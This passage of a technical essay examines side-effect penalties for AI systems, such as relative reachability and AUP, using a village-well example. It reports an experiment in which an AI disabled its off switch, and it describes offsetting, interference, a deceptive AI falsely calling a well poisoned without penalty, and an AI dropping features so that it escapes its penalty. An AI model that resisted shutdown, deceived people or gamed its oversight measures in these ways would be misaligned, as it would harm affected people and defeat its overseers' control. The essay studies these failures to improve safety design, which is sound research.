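### Would relative reachability register the blocked hallway?

In the revised paper, Yang and colleagues claim that measures based on reachability would register no change when an assistant disempowers a bystander. They argue for this in their discussion of earlier work, but they don't compute a reachability penalty for any of their grids. Their description of relative reachability also omits that it measures which states the AI can reach, and the answer depends on this.

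If the assistant can pull the box back, the claim is roughly right. The undiscounted penalty for the boxes is zero, and the discounted one is small. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, it is at most 0.02 if the assistant needs two steps to put things back. The same is true of the assistant that can move any box. A freeze wears off after four steps, which limits the discounted penalty to about 0.04 if everything else can be as it was by then.

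The claim fails for the assistant that can only push. If it wedges a box where it can't get behind the box, it can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so even the undiscounted penalty is above zero. The hallway is blocked for the bystander whether or not the assistant can remove the box, but relative reachability would register the block only when the assistant can't.

A full calculation would be more complicated because the state also includes the two people's positions. The user keeps walking while the bystander waits behind a box, and some combinations of their positions may never recur. Relative reachability could register that as a loss, though for reasons that have little to do with the bystander being stuck. Measuring the size of this effect would require running the penalty on these grids.

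The empowerment estimate registers the blocked hallway because it assumes that the assistant moves at random, so it gives little weight to the chance that the assistant will move the box out of the bystander's way. Relative reachability instead assumes that the assistant will do whatever it takes to reach each state, including moving the box. Neither assumption is a forecast of what the assistant will actually do, and for the assistant that never pulled the box back, even the assumption of random movement overstated the bystander's chance of getting through.

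### Ordering the repair

There are good reasons to treat reversible changes leniently. In an account published by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna objected to penalties that measure only the distance from the default outcome, because they don't distinguish reversible effects from irreversible ones. An AI that had to avoid both equally could hardly take ordinary actions such as opening a door. People also lose much less when a well is locked for an afternoon than when it is filled with rubble.

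The fuller defence is that somebody can order the AI to put things right. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced AUP, describes reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the AI acts on it, and the designers correct it after seeing what went wrong. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, because the designers can redirect it. If it breaks expensive equipment, correcting its reward afterwards doesn't bring the equipment back. On this view, a penalty works if the AI can still do the right thing once somebody tells it what that is. By that standard, locking a well is acceptable, since the designers can tell the AI to unlock it.

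Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that side effects matter because they rule out later tasks, and this argument supports the same defence. The AI can still perform the task "open the well". But that ability is useful only to whoever sets the AI's tasks, and the villagers don't set them. If the company that runs the AI earns money on every bucket, it has no obvious reason to give the order. It may not even learn that anything needs correcting, because its figures show more deliveries and no thirst.

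The AI must also accept the correction. Turner and colleagues make this a condition of their argument, writing that people "must remain able to implement the correction". A penalty that counts only losses can undermine this condition. If the AI will be shut down unless it acts, staying switched on increases what it can reach compared with doing nothing, and a losses-only penalty ignores increases. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a world where the AI could disable its off switch. Under losses-only relative reachability, the AI disabled the switch when the baseline was a world in which it never acted. It left the switch alone when the penalty also counted gains, or when the baseline was the starting state.

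The penalty for the lock was low because a working AI could open it. But even if the AI accepts shutdown, the designers might switch it off for bad behaviour before it has opened the well, and then nobody could open it. The villagers would also lose their deliveries, so they have a strong reason to want the AI kept running, however badly it behaves.

In one respect, a lock gives the AI's operator more power over households than rubble does, because the operator can have the AI open the well for those that pay and keep it shut for the rest.

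The defence works when an overseer who acts for the villagers quickly finds out that the well is closed, the AI obeys, and the villagers can manage until it is open again. It would be safer still if the well could be opened with the AI switched off, say with a spare key in the village hall. But then the villagers could open it themselves, so they would never have lost access to the well.

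## Which losses does the baseline attribute to the AI?

The penalty counts a lost well against the AI only if the village would still have it in the baseline, so choosing a baseline means choosing a rule for which losses the AI is responsible for. The usual baselines differ most on losses that happen through other people's choices.

### Three comparison states

The starting-state baseline, $s_0$, is the state the world was in when the AI began. The inaction baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would have reached by step $t$ if the AI had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state it would have reached if the AI had skipped only its latest action. The number in brackets is the step at which the AI stops acting. The village calculations so far have used the stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced.

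They link each baseline to an assumption about how the world came to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that things were in good order when the AI arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that events already under way would have put them in order. The stepwise baseline assumes that people keep rearranging things in response to what the AI does, so the latest arrangement is the one to respect. Under the stepwise assumption, villagers who stop maintaining a well because they now get water deliveries have rearranged their own affairs.

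### Sushi and Vase

In Sushi, the AI earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the conveyor belt on the way adds no steps. Once the customer has eaten the dish, nobody can bring back the states in which it was on the belt. That is a loss relative to the starting state, and Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability with this baseline made the AI remove the dish. The AI scored 0, compared with 0.8 with no penalty, on a scale where 1 means leaving the meal alone. It scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline, because the customer eats in those baselines too.

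Preventing other people's changes to the world in this way is called interference. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a formal test for it, which removes the task reward and checks whether the AI could still score better by departing from a default such as doing nothing. In their version of Sushi, an AI rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable took the dish in every episode when it had no baseline, and never took it when its baseline was doing nothing from the start.

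The Vase environment, in which the AI earns points by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, exposes a fault in the inaction baseline. In that baseline the vase soon breaks, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation, and a discounted penalty for it recurs at every step. With discounted relative reachability, the AI rescued the vase, collected its points and then undid the rescue by putting the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting. It scored 0, against 0.98 for an AI with no penalty. Offsetting disappeared under the stepwise baseline, which penalises the rescue only once, at the same step as the reward. It also disappeared under undiscounted relative reachability, which never penalised the rescue.

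These failures are better evidence than the successes, which again depended on a tuned $\beta$. Neither taking the sushi nor returning the vase reduces the AI's task reward, so even a tiny penalty can make the AI do either.

Offsetting could also leave the village without a well. Suppose a storm ruins the only well and the AI earns a fee for rebuilding it. In the inaction baseline the well is still in ruins, so at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the AI incurs an illustrative penalty of 0.005 every day the new well stands. Wrecking the well would end the penalty and would not count as a loss, even though people may by then have planted gardens that need the water. The reason *Low impact agency* gives for fearing late offsetting is that other people may have made decisions that rely on the change.

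Sometimes, though, we want the AI to undo what it has done. Under the stepwise baseline, an AI that had locked a well had a slight reason to leave it shut. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty continues until the well is opened, so the total penalty also grows with the length of the loss. In the earlier village, deterring the AI from locking all three wells for thirty days took a $\beta$ of about 60,600. With the inaction baseline, the three locks incur a total penalty of 0.0074 every day, so a $\beta$ of about 4,040 outweighs the extra 30 points a day.

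Krakovna and colleagues changed their recommendation for a similar reason. In 2019 they favoured the stepwise baseline, but in 2020 they recommended inaction from the start and suggested using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. An AI that earned points for every step the vase stayed intact would have no reason to put it back. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may be large enough to make the AI ignore side effects of the finished state, and that it gives the AI a reason to avoid being shut down. They also say that many tasks, such as delivering water, have no finished state. They regard offsetting as unsolved and call for a new baseline.

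### A well that people give up

In all these cases the AI itself moves the vase or locks the well. It can also make people lose an alternative without touching it. Suppose villagers clear the silt from their only well every morning. After ten daily deliveries in a row, they stop clearing it, and the well silts up for good. A day without a delivery resets the count to zero.

As an illustration, suppose the model has 11 states. In ten of them the well works and the AI has made 0 to 9 deliveries in a row, and in the other the well is closed. For simplicity, the well closes on the day of the tenth consecutive delivery. Without discounting, the AI can reach all 11 states while the well works, because it can always skip a day and start a new run, but only one state after the well closes. The table compares this loss with the loss when villagers choose to close the well, say to build a school on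 the site, in a village where the AI has delivered nothing.

| Baseline | Well silts up after the tenth delivery | Villagers close the well for a school |
|---|---|---|
| starting state | 10/11 that day and every day after | 10/11 that day and every day after |
| inaction | 10/11 that day and every day after | 0 |
| stepwise inaction | 10/11 on the day of the tenth delivery only | 0 |

The starting-state baseline registers the silted well and the school in exactly the same way. The AI could avoid the penalty for the well by occasionally skipping a delivery, which would suit everyone, but it could also avoid the penalty for the school by taking the builders' tools. This is the same problem as in Sushi, with a planning decision in place of a meal. A penalty that protects people's alternatives by stopping them from giving any up takes away their choice to do so.

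The inaction baseline distinguishes the two closures if the model predicts people correctly. The model has to predict that, without deliveries, the villagers would go on clearing the silt. If it predicts that they would have lost interest anyway, the well is closed in both worlds and the penalty is zero. The AI also has to foresee the effect of the tenth delivery, because learning about a permanent closure by trial and error would require closing the well.

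In the 2019 experiments, the AI had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had the AI learn this from experience. In any state where it had never tried doing nothing, it assumed that doing nothing would change nothing. This assumption errs on the side of caution for the silted well, because the baseline contains a working well. But if a well were about to collapse by itself, the baseline would attribute the collapse to the AI and give it a reason to interfere.

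Under the stepwise baseline, the AI is penalized only for the tenth delivery, because it could stop after any of the first nine and the villagers would carry on clearing. If $\beta$ is high enough, the AI's best course is to deliver for nine days, skip one and begin again, and the well survives. But the penalty applies only once. At a $\beta$ of 2,000 it is about 1,818 points, and an AI that earns an extra 30 points a day from a village without a well recovers that in 61 days. Under the inaction baseline, the AI would lose 1,818 points every day.

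### Losing a well a little at a time

A stepwise baseline can register gradual losses, even when no single step does much, if the model represents the small steps. Suppose the villagers close the well after ten deliveries in total, so that skipping a day doesn't reset the count. Each delivery then puts one of the 11 states permanently out of reach and incurs a penalty of 1/11, so the ten together incur the same 10/11.

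The penalty also registers losses that happen by chance. Suppose each delivery carries a 1% risk that the villagers permanently abandon the well, and the model has two states, working and closed. The penalty is 1/2 if the well closes, so a delivery incurs 0.005 on average. Over 100 deliveries the expected total is 0.32, because there is a 63% probability that the well has closed by then. In the long run the total approaches 0.5, the same as the penalty for wrecking the well in a single action.

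The AI may still make the deliveries when the penalty registers their risk correctly, because the reward can be larger than the penalty. At a $\beta$ of 2,000, a risk of 0.5% per delivery lowers its score by an average of 5 points a day. If a day's deliveries earn 10 points, the AI will deliver every day, and the well will have an 84% chance of closing within a year.

The AI's share of the loss is harder to measure when people might give up the well anyway. Suppose the daily risk of this is 1% without a delivery and 3% with one. The AI adds two percentage points, so the expected penalty should be 0.01. But if the model draws chance events separately for the real village and the baseline, the expected penalty is about 0.015. Even a delivery that added no risk would incur about 0.005, because the villagers might by chance give up the well in the real village but not in the baseline.

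Krakovna and colleagues discuss a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want to compare the AI's action with what would have happened given the same luck, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues report a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. In the village, comparing 3% with 1% gives the right answer. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way.

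### Two suppliers

A loss escapes the penalty if it has two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose two AIs, run by rival companies, both deliver water every day, and the villagers give up their well after ten days in a row with at least one delivery. If the first AI had skipped the tenth day, or had never delivered at all, the villagers would still have given up the well because of the second AI's deliveries. The well is therefore closed in the first AI's baseline, whether that baseline is stepwise or assumes inaction from the start, so the first AI's penalty is zero. The second AI's penalty is zero for the same reason, even though the two AIs together caused the closure.

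Neither AI could have saved the well alone, so this is arguably correct. The households also have two suppliers now, so neither company can demand much. But if the second company later pulls out, its AI stops acting, which adds no penalty under the stepwise baseline, and the first AI carries on as before. With no well and no rival supplier, a household's dependence on the first AI is then 10, the maximum in this example, and neither penalty registers the change.

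The starting-state baseline would penalise both AIs in full, at the price of interference. Another approach is to measure the joint harm and divide it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study the opposite case: warehouse robots that do no harm alone but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty $H$, and each robot $i$ receives a share of it in proportion to

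$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H_{\max} + \epsilon + H - H_i\right)$$

Here $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible joint penalty, $H_i$ is the lowest that robot $i$ could have achieved by changing only its own part, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The formula was designed for robots that are harmless alone, but it gives a usable answer for the two suppliers. Neither could have lowered the harm, so $H - H_i$ is zero for both, and each receives half. If the closed well counts as the largest possible harm and one AI stops delivering, its share falls to a third and the other's rises to two thirds. Blaming an idle machine for a third of the harm is odd, but the smaller share gives each AI a reason to stop. However, the monitor needs authority over both companies' machines and a penalty function for the harm, which designers must supply or learn from human feedback.

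### Predicting what happens next

The stepwise baseline has a gap of its own when effects are delayed. If the AI puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Researchers fill this gap with an inaction rollout, which predicts how events would unfold from a given state if the AI did nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues replace the reachability of each state $s$ with its average along the rollout:

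$$RV_s(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(x_k; s)$$

The state $x_k$ is the state the world would reach $k$ steps after $x$ if the AI stayed idle. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty is the average fall in $RV_s$ from the baseline to the current state, again counting only losses.

Suppose the AI locks a well whose pump will rust solid if nobody uses it for 30 days. The model has three states: open, locked and rusted. Without a rollout, the undiscounted penalty for locking is still zero. With a rollout and $\gamma = 0.99$, the time after the pump rusts carries $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, of the rollout's total weight, and two of the three states are out of reach during that time. The penalty is therefore $0.74 \times 2/3$, or 0.49. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two predictions only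 at the ninth step of a 20-step episode, which is simpler but would miss rust that sets in after 30 days.

Even after the AI has been idle for $k$ steps, $R(x_k; s)$ assumes that it takes the best possible actions from $x_k$ onwards, so the rollout does not test what would happen to the village if the AI withdrew. Suppose the pump never rusts and the AI is idle for a year. The well stays locked all year, but the AI could open it on any day, so the undiscounted penalty is zero, just as it was without the rollout. To test withdrawal, one would have to check whether the villagers could get water at each $x_k$ if the AI never acted again. With a locked well, they would be unable to do so from the first day onwards.

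Lindner and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism of rollouts, that they are too pessimistic about the AI. A rollout assumes the AI never moves again, so an AI that jumps cannot plan its landing. Similarly, an AI that takes the cover off a well to clean it would be penalised as if it were going to leave the well uncovered. They suggest predicting events with the AI's current policy. That would give a better forecast, but it would still assume that the AI could do its best from each predicted state.

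### What counts as doing nothing

Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty. Turner and colleagues intended this, but it means the AI isn't penalized for neglect. Suppose the AI takes over the job of clearing the silt, and the villagers throw away their tools. If the penalty is computed with a rollout, the AI incurs it on the day it takes over, because the rollout predicts that the well will now close if the AI is idle. After that, the AI can stop clearing at any time without further penalty. Under the inaction baseline, it would incur the penalty if the well actually closed, because in that baseline the villagers never gave up the job.

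Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an AI that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the AI incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. Neither inaction baseline would penalise an assistant for leaving a bystander trapped where it found them.

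Calling a loss neglect assumes that doing nothing is a sensible standard, which it isn't for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an AI driver would then incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline is a car that has already crashed. Starting the comparison earlier may not help because, as Lindner and colleagues note, the AI may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

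With a stepwise baseline, the more the village relies on the AI to keep its wells safe, the less the penalty protects them from the AI. Suppose the AI operates a sluice that keeps the river away from the three wells, and one idle day would flood them all beyond repair. Every stepwise baseline then contains three ruined wells, so the AI could smash all three without penalty.

A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues expect such defaults to be hard to define without referring to the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, still leaves the choice to the designer, since it defines the AUP penalty relative to one designated baseline action.

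Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on, while later papers usually use one in which the AI is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues observe that an AI's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For example, villagers who see a water-delivery machine parked in the square may stop clearing their well before the machine has delivered any water. The penalty counts the loss of the well if the baseline is a village that never had the machine, but it is zero if the baseline includes the parked machine, because the well is lost there too.

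## How does the description of the state decide which losses count?

However carefully a designer chooses the baseline, the penalty can register only the distinctions in the AI's state description. A coarse description can hide the loss of a well completely, but it can also make the penalty largest for breaking the last well. Adding detail doesn't reliably help, because some kinds of detail shrink the penalty for the last well almost to nothing.

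### Merging situations into cells

A state description groups different situations together and treats each group as one state. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as a function $\phi$ that maps each full state to a merged one. If $\phi$ records only whether at least one well works, a village with three working wells and a village with only the far one working map to the same merged state.

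Reachability carries over to cells. For a cell $C$, let

$$R(x;C) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;C)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;C)$ now counts the steps until the AI first enters any state in $C$. With $m$ cells, relative reachability becomes

$$d_\phi(c;b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{C} \max\big(0,\ R(b;C) - R(c;C)\big)$$

A loss that lies wholly inside one cell can then go unpenalized. Suppose the baseline $b$ and the current state $c$ are in the same cell, and for every policy starting at $b$ there is one starting at $c$ that takes the village through the same cells, at the same steps, with the same probabilities. The best policy for getting from $b$ to any cell $C$ then has a match that does equally well from $c$, so $R(c;C)$ is at least as large as $R(b;C)$. No difference in the sum is positive, so the penalty is zero, even with discounting or a larger $\beta$.

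The condition about matching matters because the penalty can register the loss of a spare well even when the village stays in the same cell. Suppose the description records only which working well is the best one: near, middle, far or none. If the AI breaks the far well while the others still work, the village stays in the cell "near". But the AI can no longer bring about "far", one of the four cells, so the penalty is 1/4.

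That result assumes the AI works out reachability from the full situation and uses the cells only as targets. If its model contains only the cells, the village is in the same state before and after the breakage, so the penalty is zero no matter what the AI has lost.

A model made only of cells can also be wrong about what the AI can reach. Abel defines a merged state's transition probabilities as a weighted average of those of the situations inside it. Suppose the AI's own water source has run dry, and the model merges an empty kitchen near a working well with an empty kitchen near a ruined one, giving each equal weight. A villager fetches water the next day if the well works, but nobody ever does if it is ruined. The model averages these into a 50% chance of water each day, which wrongly implies that water is certain to arrive eventually even in the village with the ruined well.

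### Three wells, four descriptions

The next illustrative calculation again uses wells that nobody can repair, with no discounting and the stepwise baseline. The AI breaks the near, middle and far wells in turn. It earns an extra 900 points over thirty days from a village with no wells. The last column gives the $\beta$ above which the penalty for breaking the last well exceeds those extra earnings.

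| What the description records | Near | Middle | Far | $\beta$ needed to protect the last well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each well separately | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 7,200 |
| whether at least one well works | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1,800 |
| whether villagers have water | 0 | 0 | 0 | no value is enough |
| each well separately, with nine conditions for a working one | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 100,000 |

A household's dependence rises by 1, 2 and 6 over the same three steps.

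The description "at least one well works" has two cells, and the AI can reach both until it breaks the last well, when it loses one of them. "Villagers have water" also has two cells, but the AI never loses either, because it can fill the kitchens from its own source or leave them empty by breaking any remaining wells and keeping the cart at home. The first description registers the loss of the last alternative more strongly than the detailed description does. The second is just as coarse as the first but can't register that loss, because it treats water from a well and water from the AI as the same thing. It therefore removes the distinction between getting something from a supplier and getting it elsewhere, which Emerson's definition depends on.

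To get the nine conditions, suppose the bucket in each working well can hang at any of nine heights, and the AI can move it freely. Each well then has ten possible conditions, including broken, and the village has 1,000 states. Breaking the near well removes 900 of them, breaking the middle well removes 90 of the remaining 100, and breaking the far well removes 9 of the last 10. Nobody cares how high the buckets hang, but including the height in the description of the state cuts the penalty for the last well from 1/8 to less than 1/100.

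Describing broken wells in detail has a different effect. If a working well has one condition and a broken one has nine, such as different ways the AI can arrange the rubble, the penalties are almost equal, at 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and protecting the last well takes a $\beta$ of about 11,100. So a designer who describes working wells in detail protects the last one less effectively than a designer who describes the rubble in detail.

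"At least one well works" is the best of the four for protecting the last well, but it leaves the other two unprotected. At a $\beta$ of 2,000, the AI would not break the last well for 900 points, but it would run its cart over the first two to save a minute. If a storm then ruined the last one, the village would have no wells left, and the AI would incur no penalty because the stepwise baseline would include the storm too. The inaction baseline would penalize this, because the near and middle wells would have survived the storm if the AI had never acted.

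### Alternatives that leave no physical trace

So far, every lost alternative has been a physical object. People also depend on what they know, whom they can ask and what they are allowed to do, but a model of physical objects usually represents states that differ only in these ways as the same state.

| What villagers lose | What still looks the same | What the description would have to record |
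|---|---|---|
| skill | the pump and its spare parts | who can mend the pump |
| knowledge | a clean spring in the woods | who knows where it is and believes it is safe |
| trust and contacts | the next village's well | whether its owners would let these villagers draw |
| legal permission | a working well on common land | who has the right to use it |
| a rival supplier's willingness to return | the road and the empty depot | on what terms the rival would come back |

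The penalty can register such losses later, through their physical consequences. Suppose water deliveries leave the village's only pump mender without work, and she moves away. The pump still works, so the village stays in the same cell. If the pump would have failed in 30 days anyway, an inaction rollout with $\gamma = 0.99$ puts 74% of its weight on the time after the failure. With two cells, "pump works" and "pump broken", and an AI that cannot mend pumps, the penalty is 0.37. If the pump would last another five years, the time after the failure gets only about a hundred-millionth of the weight. Even in the 30-day case, the penalty reaches 0.37 only if the AI's predictions take account of the mender, although the penalty's cells don't.

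In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define these side effects as unrequested changes to what people or other agents know or believe. They include false beliefs, ignorance and, in some cases, true beliefs that lead people into harm. In one of their examples, a changed password leaves the account in place but locks its owner out. They also point out that commonly used reward functions depend on the state of the environment and not on anyone's beliefs.

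The experiments take place in a small simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from another cupboard, cooks a meal and puts everything away. Then a person comes in who hasn't watched the robot and can't see through cupboard doors. When the robot optimized only for its own task, it left everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. A person who needed the dishes lost 7 points searching for them, and a person who would look in only one cupboard never finished the task.

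Klassen and colleagues then added to the robot's reward the person's expected reward, calculated from what the person had been able to observe. The robot gave up 4 points of its own reward to return each item to its original place, and the person lost nothing in any of the five experiments. When the robot assumed that the person could see everything, it protected them less well. In a test with a wet floor, it had no reason to walk around a warning sign, because it assumed the person could see the water. The person slipped and lost 10 points, as with the unmodified robot. Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, and the experiments are tiny, but they isolate the problem, because both modified robots considered the person's welfare and only the one that allowed for the person's ignorance avoided the harm.

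Undiscounted relative reachability would give the moved dishes a penalty of zero, since the robot could always move them back. Adding people's knowledge to the state description can make matters worse, because the penalty can then discourage the AI from telling people about an alternative while letting it talk them out of one. Suppose the model records whether the villagers know about the spring in the woods. If the AI tells them, they can't unlearn it, so the AI can no longer reach the state in which they don't know, and the penalty is 1/2. Now suppose the AI tells them, falsely, that the near well is poisoned. As long as they would believe a correction, the AI can restore their old belief at any time, so the penalty is zero.

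Once a model recorded the losses in the table's other rows, the penalty would treat them differently. Without discounting, an AI that could train a new mender would incur no penalty for driving the old one away. Trust between villages is harder to restore on demand, so the penalty would register its loss if the AI could detect it. But Klassen and colleagues describe beliefs as largely unobservable, and much the same is true of trust and of a departed company's plans. The AI would have to estimate these distinctions, and its errors would carry over into the penalty.

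### A description that is sound for the task

Designers usually leave such things out because a good model for a task is supposed to omit whatever the task doesn't need. In an example from Abel, an agent has to walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. Its distance from the exit matters but its sideways position does not, so a designer can merge all the squares in each row and the agent can still find the best route. If there were a vase against the left-hand wall, the merged description would not distinguish a route that hits it from one that doesn't.

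Abel makes "what the task doesn't need" precise with five conditions for merging two states, taken from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The strictest requires that every action earn the same reward in both states and lead to each merged state with the same probability. The loosest requires only that the best policy choose the same action in both. Li and colleagues proved that merging under the loosest condition can lose the best policy, while merging under any of the other four never does. But all five depend on the task's reward, either directly or through the policies that maximise it, so none of them protects a distinction that matters only to somebody else.

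Suppose the AI earns a point for each house on a fixed delivery round, and fills its cart from its own source. The state of the wells affects neither its reward nor its ability to deliver, so even the strictest condition allows a designer to merge all 8 of their states into one. The AI's delivery performance will not change, and it will incur no penalty for any well its cart crushes.

If the village instead orders more water once its wells are gone, the strictest condition forbids that merger, because the same day's work earns different rewards. The description must at least distinguish having wells from having none, and breaking the last well can then incur a penalty of 1/2. So a description that is sound for the task tends to include the wells when the AI could gain reward by destroying them, and to omit them when it would destroy them by accident. This offers some reassurance about deliberate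 harm, but none about accidents like breaking the vase, the case that side-effect penalties were invented for.

One could instead require the description to be sound for the penalty. Without discounting, one could then safely merge two states only if the AI could get from each to the other with certainty, and one would have to weight each cell by the number of states in it. The model would then keep every irreversible difference, whether or not anybody cared about it, so it would hardly be simpler than the full model. It would still merge a locked well with an open one if the AI held the key.

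In their survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) attribute side effects to AI models and objectives that cover only some aspects of the world, while the AI's actions affect others. Whether an AI can observe a side effect generally depends on its state representation and sensors, and they classify relative reachability as a method for side effects that the AI can observe. An AI can also observe an effect without knowing that it is bad. In their example, a robot may see the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that people mind scratches.

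Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, see both a danger and an opportunity in models learned from data. When one person writes the goal and the model together, the model tends to contain only what the goal needs. A learned model may contain far more, including effects the person setting the goal never thought of, which gives a planner the chance to avoid them. But if the model cannot describe a side effect, nobody can directly tell the planner to avoid it. They therefore want model-learning methods to capture more of an action's effects than any single objective requires, and warn that safety methods will otherwise be inadequate.

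*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner can find a route that spares the animals, or clean up a few squares, only because the researchers wrote into the model whether each square was contaminated. The truck's task of reaching the factory did not require this information. The question of what to include in the description also arises for working systems, whether a learned encoder supplies the description or a programmer lists the tool calls to check.

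### Can a description be neutral about values?

Relative reachability was originally appealing because nobody would have to say what matters. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid "defining disruptions in terms of predefined state features", because this takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex and varied environments. They called some rival methods promising but not yet general because they relied on such features. One such method asks a supervisor which features of the environment the AI may change.

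Their formula does not name any features, but it sums over a set of states that somebody has already defined. In a gridworld, the rules of the game define those states, for example by which squares the AI and the box are on. A village has no such rules, so someone has to choose how to describe it. With the same formula and baseline, the penalty for breaking the last well was 0, 0.009, 1/8 or 1/2, depending on the description. The choice of description therefore determined how much the loss counted, although the formula was supposed to make such choices unnecessary.

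The obvious neutral choice is to describe everything. Krakovna herself has explained why this would fail. In the real world, things that people don't care about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules, would probably dominate the penalty. The village shows how badly. Suppose that every action, including doing nothing, sets the air on a course that never repeats. Then the AI can't reach from the current state any of the states it could have reached from the baseline, so $R(c;s)$ is zero for all of them and the penalty reduces to

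$$d_{RR}(c;b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s R(b;s)$$

The formula no longer depends on the current state. Opening a door and wrecking a well incur the same penalty, and only doing nothing avoids it. More generally, Lindner and colleagues say that in an environment this sensitive, an AI with a high $\beta$ does nothing, and an AI with a $\beta$ low enough to let it act may cause real harm, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harm from chaotic change.

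Merging all arrangements of the air solves this part of the problem, because the AI can then reach a village with three working wells from either course of events. Krakovna suggested that an AI unable to perceive air molecules would merge these arrangements automatically, because they would look the same to it, as they do to us. However, she cautioned against limiting an AI to human perception, since people also care about things they can't see, such as poisonous gas in a room. Similarly, a description limited to what villagers can see and taste would merge a clean well with one that contains arsenic.

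Lindner and colleagues report similar advice from Armstrong and Levinstein, who warn that overly fine features lead an AI to base decisions on irrelevant details. For instance, a system that forecasts online sales does better with broad totals than with a model of every customer. Lindner and colleagues doubt that using coarse features is enough. Coarse features such as the weather can also be sensitive to small disturbances, and only some of the resulting changes matter. Walking across a field may alter next month's weather, which is usually of no concern unless the result is a hurricane. Telling which changes matter requires a judgement about which effects are bad, and Lindner and colleagues would build that judgement into the measure of deviation.

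It may not matter much whether the judgement goes into the measure or the description, but somebody has to make it. Even the claim that any one well can replace another is a claim about particular people. Suppose one household can walk to all three wells, but another has an elderly owner who can reach only the near one. When the near well breaks, the second household's dependence on the AI rises from 1 to 10, but the penalty is zero because "at least one well works" is still true. A description that recorded which households still had a usable well would do much better, though somebody would have to find out how far the elderly owner can walk. It would have three cells: both households, only the first, and neither. Breaking the near, middle and far wells in turn would then incur penalties of 1/3, 0 and 1/3.

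Krakovna thought that the difficulty of filtering out irrelevant factors might make it impossible for a measure to be both useful and truly neutral about values. She did not consider neutrality important in itself, but cared whether designing the measure was easier than learning human values in general. The village example gives some hope that it is, because one can say which wells each household can use without knowing how much anyone values water or how to weigh water against schools and orchards. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna was less confident that designing the measure would be easier.

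She also pointed to a method that gets some of this information without asking anyone. It examines the world as the AI finds it, on the assumption that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. Three wells with new ropes and swept covers are good evidence that villagers want wells. An overgrown well, unused for years, looks unwanted, although villagers may turn to it if the others fail. As Krakovna and colleagues observe, the method relies on state features, so it can learn that people care about wells only if the description already includes them.

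A good description of the state may also change over time. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced AI might benefit from changing its own features to better predict the consequences of its actions, and designers would then no longer control how fine or coarse those features were. An AI on a fixed delivery round could drop the wells from its model because they had never helped it predict anything about its deliveries. The AI would then no longer be penalized for breaking a well, even though the penalty formula would be the same one the villagers approved.

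## What do penalties and reversibility checks in working systems leave out?

Side-effect penalties for environments larger than a gridworld leave out most of the states that relative reachability sums over. Reversibility checks, which are used to decide whether a language-model agent may call a software tool, leave out most effects outside the system's own records. Either method can therefore miss the loss of a human alternative.

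### Too many pairs of states

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. If the model includes only wells, and no people or carts, the earlier village with ten wells has 1,024 states and about a million pairs. With thirty wells, it has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs.

In their 2019 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated these values from the AI's experience. They first treated every state as unreachable from every other. Whenever the AI took a step, they updated each pair of states that the step connected, assuming that the same action always has the same result. So a state that the AI has never found a way to reach adds nothing to the penalty. For example, if the AI has never seen a village in which only the far well works and it breaks the far well first, the penalty doesn't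 include the loss of that state.

Their baseline also came from a simulator, which for a real village would have to predict how people behave.

### Fewer states to compare

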